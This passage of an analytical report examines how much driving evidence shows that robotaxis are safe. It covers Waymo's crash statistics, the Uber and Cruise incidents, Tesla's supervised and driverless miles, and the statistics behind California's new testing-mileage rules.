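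Waymo's crash rate depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Counting only the 25 driverless crashes that the researchers were sure a person would report gives 0.50 per million miles. Counting all 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos that remained after the exclusions gives 7.4, nearly twice the police-reported human rate. That comparison is unfair, because the 7.4 includes scrapes that no person would report, while the human rate includes only crashes serious enough for the police. Anyone who divides the federal crash count by Waymo's mileage and compares the result with the human rate makes the same mistake.

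The two analyses also use different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. Their figure covers a much larger area, including Oakland, and isn't corrected for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo's gives extra weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own analysis and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues'.

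The institute's study is not fully independent, because it uses Waymo's own mileage. No federal rule requires companies to publish their miles, and Waymo is the only developer that released enough for a comparison. IIHS president David Harkey, quoted in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues also think reading every crash description will be unsustainable once fleets grow. They recommend mandatory mileage reports by month and location, which would let researchers judge Waymo's competitors too.

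### Whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people

Deaths are still too rare for so clear an answer. Suppose that Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the RAND benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a steady rate, they follow the Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k deaths when the expected number is m is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

For a car five times as safe as human drivers, the expected number of deaths over 275 million miles, m, is 0.60. The chance of no deaths is e^(−0.60), or 55%, so the car would fail a test that allows no deaths nearly half the time. For longer tests that allow up to one, two or three deaths, the chance of passing is the probability of no deaths plus the probability of each other number allowed.

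| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Expected deaths if the car is 80% safer | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 0.60 | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 0.95 | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 1.26 | 87% |
| 3 | 711 million | 1.55 | 93% |

At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, Waymo would reach 435 million miles around April 2027 and 578 million around the end of that year.

Waymo vehicles have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and killed a man. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* says police arrested the Tesla's driver. *Waymo Crash Data*, a tally of federal reports by the law firm DiMarco \| Araujo \| Montevideo, also lists one death in 2025 up to 17 March. In August 2026, after the period Waymo's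 figures cover, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Waymo caused either death. But the benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so the San Francisco crash means Waymo fails the failure-free test. Excluding that crash because the Waymo car was waiting at a red light would be reasonable only if the human benchmark also excluded such crashes.

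Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on them. Its count of serious crashes, which includes fatal ones, implies no more than about three fatal crashes by June 2026, unless some lacked police reports.

The national benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It includes freeways and rural roads and counts deaths, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets and counts vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data are a closer match. Human drivers in their four urban areas were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Part of the gap from RAND's 1.09 exists because a two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicles.

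By this benchmark, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. A test that allows one fatal crash needs 215 million miles, and a test that allows two needs 286 million. Waymo's record would therefore be long enough if the San Francisco crash were the only fatal one, but slightly too short if there were a second.

Even this benchmark may be too lenient, because Waymo drives on slower streets. About 20% of the human crashes in the institute's data happened where the speed limit was above 45 miles per hour, and none of Waymo's did. Through the end of 2024, Waymo had driven 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Human drivers would have had a 33% chance of doing the same over that distance.

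Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation suggests that the software avoids many fatal mistakes people make, but it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

### What the crash rates leave out

Some safety advocates consider the data incomplete, as Hawkins reported in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). One concern is that Waymo analyses its own record. The company replies that it published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, said in Waymo's June update that the company was driving enough for direct comparisons and that consistency across cities strengthened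 the conclusions.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also studied insurance claims, and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25 million miles. The reductions were almost as large compared with human drivers in recent car models, so newer vehicles alone do not explain them. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, a US insurers' association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently.

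A second concern is that Waymo chooses where to drive. It operates in areas it has mapped in detail, and its cities have little snow. Waymo responds that it compares its cars with people driving in the same places, which is a fair answer for those places but provides little evidence about a snowy city. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day. This may put Waymo at a disadvantage, since 41% of its crashes in the institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Nobody has published the mileage needed to check this.

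The record also pools many versions of the software. Waymo says that recent miles make up most of the total and that dividing them by version would make the results less precise. It approves each release using a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The pooled record is therefore good evidence about past releases as a group but weaker evidence about the next one.

Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, which complicates the injury figures because fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes did. Empty driving could still add traffic. Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the safety benefit, but this understates its case. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its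 cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced to cancel the reduction in injury crashes.

Robotaxis can also cause harm without a collision. The Verge Today describes them blocking ambulances and entering construction zones. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that keeping a car from crashing is a different job from keeping its riders safe. Waymo says its figures include any crash that results when one of its cars stops unexpectedly, but that does not cover an ambulance delayed by a robotaxi.

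A good average safety record can hide failures in particular situations. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction zones (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). The company also stopped driving on freeways for more than two months that year. Its published comparison excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about how safe the cars are there. Federal investigators have also opened an inquiry into a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

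Waymo's cars also need help from remote staff, who assisted them in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo says that remote assistance has always been part of the design and that an outside auditor has approved the programme. The safety record therefore reflects both the cars and the remote staff, and a developer that copied the software without the staff could not assume the same results.

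### Who paid for the miles

Waymo calls itself privately funded. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the project alone until 2020. Outside investors then joined Alphabet in rounds of $3 billion in 2020, $2.5 billion in 2021 and $5.6 billion in 2024. Hawkins reported that Waymo was seeking over $15 billion more at a valuation near $100 billion, and Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026.

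Alphabet reports Waymo's losses only as part of Other Bets, a group of businesses that had an operating loss of $4.4 billion in 2024, when Waymo drove 40 million driverless miles. If half of that loss was Waymo's, it lost about $55 per driverless mile, far more than the $2 taxi fare used earlier as a rough price for test driving. Most of the money went on developing and expanding the service, which Waymo would have had to do anyway, and the safety evidence was a by-product. A company that wanted only the evidence could spend less, but it would first have to develop a self-driving car.

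Riders cover part of the cost. Waymo provided more than 14 million trips in 2025, according to its *2025 year in review* (2025). At an assumed $20 each, those trips would bring in $280 million, which is small compared with the investment. Waymo also earns nothing on miles driven without a rider. Hubbard reports that these made up 47.9% of its 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Investors and paying riders have to cover the cost of those miles, which still add to the safety record.

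Other road users took part in the trials without being asked. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 24 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, compared with about 200 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The public also paid for the police records and federal reporting system that made the comparison possible, and insurers funded the institute's study.

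## Uber, Cruise and Tesla and the attempt to gather evidence faster or more cheaply

Waymo took about 17 years and spent many billions of dollars to build its record. Three competitors have tried to gather evidence faster or more cheaply. Uber put one employee in each test car instead of two, Cruise expanded its driverless service while its record was still short, and Tesla relies largely on miles that its customers drive and pay for.

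### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat. The fullest public account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes without assigning legal blame.

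Until autumn 2017, Uber required two people in each test car, one to watch the road and take over if needed, and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that made note-taking easier. The company told investigators that the change let it put more test cars on the road. It had 40 cars and 254 operators in Tempe, and with one person per car, the same staff could cover up to twice as many hours of driving.

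The change also removed the colleague who might have noticed that the operator had stopped watching the road. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds straight. Each car had a camera facing the operator, so Uber could have caught this cheaply, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's recordings.

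The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, discarding her earlier positions each time, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The software then held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no warning when it began. By the time the pause ended, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the collision, and in that case the system was designed only to slow the car gently and alert the operator.

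Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and ran both systems together.

The one-second pause probably mattered less than the failure to recognize Herzberg earlier. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that without the pause, the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour instead of 39, because Uber's limits let the software increase braking only gradually. If the software could have increased braking as quickly as Uber later allowed, the car would have hit her at about 23 miles per hour. When Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later, the car identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive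 operator would have had between two and four seconds to react.

More miles would not necessarily have exposed the problem. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had met people crossing mid-block and been trained for it. By the rule of three, 50,000 passes without a death would show only that the death rate with someone in the driver's seat was below about 1 in 17,000 passes.

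Uber appears to have been in a hurry. *The New York Times* reported days after the crash that the cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between interventions by their operators, and that Uber hoped to start a driverless service in Arizona by the end of the year. The NTSB, whose findings do not mention a deadline, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also criticized Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

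Herzberg lost her life, and her family reached a settlement with Uber on undisclosed terms. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Uber stopped all its road tests for nine months, then restarted on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. In 2020, it announced a deal to hand its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora, and invest $400 million in that company. Uber lost far more time and test driving after the crash than it had gained by no longer using a second operator in each car.

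### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran cars with no human driver on board. In August 2023, California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour, and Cruise was also expanding to other cities. Within days, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise then agreed to the state's request to halve its San Francisco fleet.

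On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. According to Cruise, its car could not have avoided hitting her. The car's software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise made things much worse over the next few days. An investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM had hired, found that Cruise planned to play regulators the full video, but connection problems prevented this in some meetings, and staff never said aloud that the car had dragged her (Fortune, 2024). Cruise sent regulators the video in the following weeks, but it showed journalists an incomplete version because it was intent on blaming the human driver. The lawyers concluded that its approach reflected "a basic misunderstanding of what regulatory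 authorities need to know".

Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's nearly 4,000 employees (Fortune, 2024). By January, the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, as were the road safety and California regulators, according to Smart Cities Dive.

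In a condensed version of the lawyers' findings, the software engineer Dan Luu partly defends Cruise, arguing that its behaviour was normal for a technology company and probably more open than that of most large ones would have been. If so, the industry's habits are poorly suited to public trials, because outsiders can learn from a crash only if they know what happened.

Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles, less than 2% of the distance needed to test its death rate even if no one died. At the human benchmark for Waymo's cities, people driving that distance would have had about 19 injury crashes, enough to detect a large difference between Cruise and human drivers, but only about one crash with a serious injury or death. Cruise had one too, which didn't prove that its cars were worse than people but was only weak evidence that they were safe, since their true rate of such crashes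 could still have been more than four times the human one.

The company also could not have relied on those miles to reveal the fault. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Over 5 million miles, the chance of seeing at least one such collision is 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. Cruise would have had to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing one. Simulating a collision in which the car had to decide whether to stop or pull over would have been a much cheaper way to look for the fault.

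In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. That is about $2,000 for every mile driven without a human driver, although, as at Waymo, most of the money went to developing the service. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, so the crash was not the only reason. GM's shareholders bore most of the financial loss, and employees lost their jobs. The pedestrian, who had not agreed to be part of the trial, received a settlement that press reports put at $8 million to $12 million.

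Cruise increased its exposure before it had much of a record, and then failed to tell regulators plainly what its most important trial had shown. It is hard to identify a particular test that the company skipped.

### Why supervised miles do not measure driverless safety

Tesla gets most of its miles from customers. They buy a car and pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, software that steers, accelerates and brakes while they watch the road and correct its mistakes. By October 2025 they had driven more than 6 billion miles with it, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). At the taxi fare of $2 a mile, those miles would have cost Tesla more than $12 billion.

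Those miles measure the safety of the software and the driver together. Suppose that the software makes dangerous errors at a rate of e per mile, that drivers correct a share c of them, and that every uncorrected error causes a crash. Leaving aside crashes that other people cause:

supervised crash rate = e × (1 − c)

driverless crash rate = e

If the supervised cars crash once every 5 million miles, they look nearly ten times as safe as human drivers, who have a reported crash about every 530,000 miles. But if the supervising drivers correct 95% of dangerous errors, the software alone would crash every 250,000 miles, or about twice as often as people do. If they correct only 80%, it would crash every million miles, or about half as often. The supervised record is consistent with both cases, and more supervised miles would not distinguish them.

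Tesla can count how often drivers take over, but that count does not give e directly. Drivers often take over when nothing bad would have happened, so engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next. Drivers also choose when to switch the software on, and may leave it off in bad weather or on difficult roads. Their attention can also change. The NTSB blamed the Uber operator's distraction on automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. As software improves, drivers may correct a smaller share of its errors, so the supervised crash rate could stay the same even though the software had improved.

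Supervised miles are much more useful for training. A large fleet meets rare situations that a small one might not meet for decades, and each correction by a driver may point to something the software should learn.

Tesla's statements about how many miles it needs mix these two purposes. In 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected worldwide regulatory approval to require about 6 billion miles. In January 2026, after customers had driven more than that, he said that safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Neither number came with a benchmark or a confidence level, so neither can be used to tell when the cars have been shown to be safe.

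Tesla had far less driving that bears on the question. At the time of the 6 billion figure, its Austin robotaxis had covered just over 250,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to VectorShift, and those cars still carried an employee to monitor safety.

### Customers as payers

In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla reported 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions, up 56% in a year. By the end of the third quarter there were 1.74 million, and more than three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America included a subscription, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Subscribers provide the car, pay for the electricity and supervise the driving, and Tesla says their subscriptions have helped raise its profit margin on cars. Waymo's investors had to cover most of the equivalent costs.

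Many customers like the product, so they get something in return. But some paid years ago for a car that would drive itself without supervision, and Tesla has acknowledged that its older computer, Hardware 3, cannot support this. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla passed over a question about free upgrades, which was among the most popular that shareholders submitted for the October 2026 call. On the same call, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027, in a version that includes the software now used in the robotaxis. Most customer miles so far have therefore been driven with different software from the robotaxis', as well as under supervision.

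Other road users share the risk but not the benefit. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in 950 reported crashes in which an airbag deployed, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, takes this count from federal crash reports. The software did not necessarily cause all of these crashes, and part of the increase must come from more people using it.

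Tesla says that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead replies that Tesla's methods understate the crashes, and that even Tesla's own safety reports show fewer miles per collision than before. Some of that decline could come from more driving off highways, which rose from 36% to 42% of miles in about a year, because city driving is harder. Neither side's figures can show how the cars would perform without human supervision.

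### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and an employee in each, and started removing the employees in January 2026. Elluswamy told investors that the driverless cars had covered more than 380,000 miles by July 22 with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total had passed one million miles by September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*) and reached nearly 2 million by the end of that month.

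On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether the total included supervised driving. For all 10 million to be driverless, weekly mileage would have had to grow by more than a fifth every week for two months. The table counts them all as driverless, as a best case, and uses the human benchmark for Waymo's cities, which may not suit the streets where Tesla drives.

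| Driverless record | Miles | Injury crashes expected from human drivers | Serious or fatal crashes expected | Chance that human drivers would have no serious or fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | 5 million | 19 | 1.1 | 35% |
| Tesla, September 2026 | 2 million | 7.5 | 0.4 | 66% |
| Tesla, December 2026, if every mile was driverless | 10 million | 38 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 271 million | 1,023 | 57 | Almost zero |

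Even 10 million driverless miles would be less than 4% of the distance required by the failure-free test for deaths. That distance could be enough to show a large difference in ordinary injury crashes, but a fair comparison would need Tesla's miles by city and a consistent count of injuries.

Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in the federal reports through September, after 19 in cars with an employee on board. Three driverless crashes happened in each month from May to July, so there had been at least six when Elluswamy reported no notable incidents. The claim may still be true if "notable" means serious, but no one can check it unless Tesla defines the word. The new two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in about its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

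The driverless crash rate appears to have fallen, although Motorhead also argues that the robotaxis are becoming less safe. Mileage grew about eightfold in the third quarter, which implies roughly 250,000 driverless miles by the end of June. There were six crashes over that distance, or about 24 per million miles, and 18 in the third quarter, or about 10 per million. With so few crashes, the improvement could be chance.

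Tesla's overall rate of 12 crashes per million miles is hard to compare with the 7.4 that the insurance institute found for Waymo when it counted nearly every reported incident, because the two counts used different filters and federal reporting rules changed between the two periods. Tesla's rate is also based on only 24 crashes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 18. Both companies' rates include events too minor to count in the police-reported human rate. In one of the Tesla events, a robotaxi hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles per hour, and a rider later said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* gives the official category as a minor injury with hospitalization. The pothole crash may well be the September crash that Motorhead lists as requiring hospital treatment.

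More troubling, a person was steering the car remotely in five crashes, three of them since Tesla began removing its onboard employees. Tesla classified one of its reports as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, but Motorhead found two in which only the written description mentioned the remote driver. In most of the five crashes, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. The crashes show that some of Tesla's "driverless" miles depend on people who can also make mistakes, though they do not show that the software drives badly. Motorhead found no similar case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and another robotaxi company, Zoox. Waymo's remote staff advise the car instead of driving it.

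Federal regulators have also reportedly sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets safety standards. The evidence so far doesn't show how the car's risk compares with a human driver's, though the requests don't mean that it is unsafe.

### Did competition shorten the tests?

All three companies had rivals and reasons to hurry. Uber wanted more test cars on the road, and Cruise was expanding alongside Waymo in San Francisco. After Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for a single week in October 2026, Musk said there was no contest, though Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Musk's pay package also rewards growth directly, with targets of a million robotaxis in operation and 10 million FSD subscriptions.

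The three cases are consistent with the idea that competition shortens tests, but they are far from proving it. Stronger evidence would be a test plan that set a number of miles in advance and a decision to cut that number after a rival's move. None of the cases offers evidence like that. Uber comes closest, because it said it reduced the staff in each car to run more cars, but it also believed the tablet had made the second person unnecessary. Cruise's failures might have happened without any competitor, since neither the misread collision nor the poor disclosure came from a race to finish a test. Tesla was already relying on customers to supervise its software before it had a robotaxi service to compete with Waymo's.

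Waymo faced many of the same rivals and still built up a long record, so competition cannot be the whole explanation. A parent company willing to fund years of losses may have mattered more. Competition can also help end testing altogether, as it did at Cruise, where GM cited the crowded market when it withdrew. Tesla has some reason to be cautious, because one bad crash could end its robotaxi business, on which it has staked much of its future. But Tesla would not bear all the harm to a pedestrian in a crash, and it has so far put most of its driverless cars in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser.

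## California's mileage minimums and whether old miles count for new software

On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that require developers of self-driving vehicles to complete a fixed number of test miles on its roads. Developers must test with a driver on board, then without one, before they open a commercial service, and each step requires a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A driverless car therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before commercial use, and a driverless truck needs a million, as the law firm Covington points out. No other state will require a specific number, according to the law firm Sidley's *California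 Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*.

### What counts as a mile

Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a mile counts if the vehicle drives it in autonomous mode, on a public road, with the right testing permit. Simulated miles and miles on a private track do not count. Developers must spread the miles throughout the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours it is built for, but the rules set no quota for night driving, rain or any particular district. Shuttles with a top speed of 25 miles per hour or less need only 10,000 miles per phase.

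Only truck developers get credit for miles driven outside California. They may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if they file the same reports that California requires for testing within the state. Conditions in those states must be at least comparable in road type, speed, climate, signs and lane markings, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. A robotaxi developer with millions of miles in Phoenix still has to drive its 50,000 miles in California.

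The miles can include crashes. Applicants report their mileage, crashes, hard braking and system failures, and the DMV decides whether the vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define, according to Covington. The rules set no benchmark or required level of confidence.

Applicants must also submit a description of their safety case, covering topics such as software testing, cybersecurity, remote assistance and what happens after a crash. The California DMV asks them to explain how their evidence supports their safety argument, but it doesn't ask for all of the evidence, which it expects to be technical and extensive. It may bring in outside experts to review the description.

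Developers pay for the test miles and cannot charge members of the public who ride in a test car. Truck developers may be better off, because California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed letting companies charge for carrying goods during tests. The application fee for driverless testing is $3,600 for up to ten vehicles, which probably would not cover an expert review of a safety case, so the public may bear part of the review's cost.

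### What the minimums can show

By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash show with 95% confidence only that the car crashes fewer than 60 times per million miles. That upper limit is about 15 times the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles in the insurance institute's study. The table applies the same calculation to each minimum, including the smaller ones required after certain changes. The human rate covers all kinds of vehicle in four urban areas, so it is only a rough guide for trucks.

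| Miles without a crash | Where the minimum applies | Highest crash rate still plausible, per million miles | Compared with human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Slow shuttles, each phase | 300 | 74 times | 96% |
| 25,000 | Light vehicles, after a listed change | 120 | 30 times | 90% |
| 50,000 | Light vehicles, each phase | 60 | 15 times | 82% |
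| 250,000 | Heavy vehicles, after a listed change | 12 | 3 times | 36% |
| 500,000 | Heavy vehicles, each phase | 6 | 1.5 times | 13% |

A car that crashes five times as often as human drivers would still have a 36% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. To show that its cars crash no more often than human drivers, a developer would need about 740,000 crash-free miles. To show the same for deaths, it would need 275 million miles without a death, or 5,500 times the 50,000-mile minimum. The first 50,000 miles are even weaker evidence than the table suggests, because a safety driver supervises the car.

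A fleet can also cover the 50,000 miles quickly. The 100 cars in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would take 20 hours, and Waymo's fleet drove that far about every two hours in the second quarter of 2026. A start-up with ten cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need 25 days. At $2 a mile, the taxi fare used earlier as a rough price, the miles would cost $100,000.

Even a minimum this low can expose a system that is far from ready. Over 50,000 miles, the open-source software that crashed once every 330 miles in simulation would have crashed about 150 times, or its safety driver would have had to prevent those crashes. The distance is also long enough to measure some surrogate events. If a car's system fails once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles will produce about 50 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 28%.

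California used to collect data on every "disengagement", meaning each time a car left autonomous mode. It now collects only takeovers that follow a system failure, after companies objected that the old count included routine and precautionary disengagements. There was a good case for the change, since *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* had argued against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements. The new count depends more on each company's judgment of what counts as a failure, but companies must report every takeover that follows one, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened.

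The minimum is best understood as an entry requirement that makes developers gain some local experience before they remove the driver and gives the regulator data and time to ask questions. Almost all the evidence that the vehicle is safe has to come from other sources. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress in spring 2026, would rely even more on such evidence. As Sidley describes it, the bill would stop states from restricting vehicles whose makers have developed a safety case.

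### Which changes require more miles

Seven kinds of change require a developer to apply again with at least 25,000 test miles for a light vehicle or 250,000 for a heavy one. They are:

- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher;
- a new area;
- different days or hours of operation;
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog;
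- a new make or model of vehicle.

Software updates are not among the seven changes that require a company to show 25,000 miles of testing. A company has to show those miles to add Sunday service, but not to replace its entire driving software, unless the new software also involves one of the seven changes.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to offer updates at least annually or as necessary to improve safety. They must not let a customer's car drive itself until it has the updates they have validated and released. A deployment permit has no expiry date, so the software could change many times before the manufacturer has to submit another safety case, although the DMV can ask for one.

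The California DMV considered stricter oversight in an earlier draft, which would have given companies ten business days to submit a revised safety case after any "material" modification. The DMV dropped this requirement after companies complained that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome. In its 2025 proposal, the department asked for the software's version number with each application, but only as a "marker in time", since versions change regularly.

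Strictly, the count should restart after every update or move to a new city, but that would be impractical. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, Waymo would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles with a single version. A restart would also penalise developers for fixing faults, since the old version could stay on the road while the repaired one had to qualify again. But giving old miles full credit assumes that the update did no harm. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to give them partial credit.

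### Conservative Bayesian inference, step by step

The conservative method spares the assessor from stating how probable every possible failure rate is. This matters most when a test has no failures, because the details of such a belief then have a large effect on the answer. The method has four steps:

1. The assessor sets the failure rate to rule out, p, such as 1 in 1,000 trials.
2. The assessor states a confidence, θ, that the system already meets a stricter engineering goal, ε, such as 1 in 10,000. Design reviews, simulation or a well-verified emergency stop might support this.
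3. Many detailed beliefs fit that one statement. The method selects the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. For a clean record, it assumes that a good system only just meets the goal and that a bad one is only just worse than p, because these two are the hardest to tell apart.
4. The assessor applies Bayes' theorem to this least favourable belief.

After n clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p is at least:

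C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The numerator is the probability that the system is good and produces a clean record. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the system is bad and produces a clean record.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the rates above and a θ of 80%. Suppose a car completes 200 driving scenarios without a failure. A system that just meets the goal has a 98.0% chance of doing this, and a system with a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000 has an 81.9% chance. Weighting these chances by 80% and 20% gives 0.8 × 0.980 = 0.784 and 0.2 × 0.819 = 0.164, so confidence rises from 80% to only 0.784 / (0.784 + 0.164), or 82.7%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,730 scenarios without a failure, compared with 3,000 for a test that uses no prior evidence.

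If the assessor also believes that no car could fail less often than once in 100,000 scenarios, then by the theorem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, one failure raises the number of scenarios needed from 1,730 to about 6,200. The least favourable belief is now that a good car would fail so rarely that a failure this early almost certainly came from a bad one.

The formula also shows how much California's rules rely on the safety case. Suppose a safety case justifies 80% confidence that a car crashes at less than a tenth of the human rate. After 50,000 crash-free miles, an assessor could be 82.8% confident that the car is no worse than human drivers. For the assessor to reach 95% after the same mileage, the safety case alone would have to justify about 94% confidence. For a truck, 500,000 crash-free miles would raise confidence from 80% to 96%, so the heavy-vehicle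 minimum could strengthen the argument substantially.

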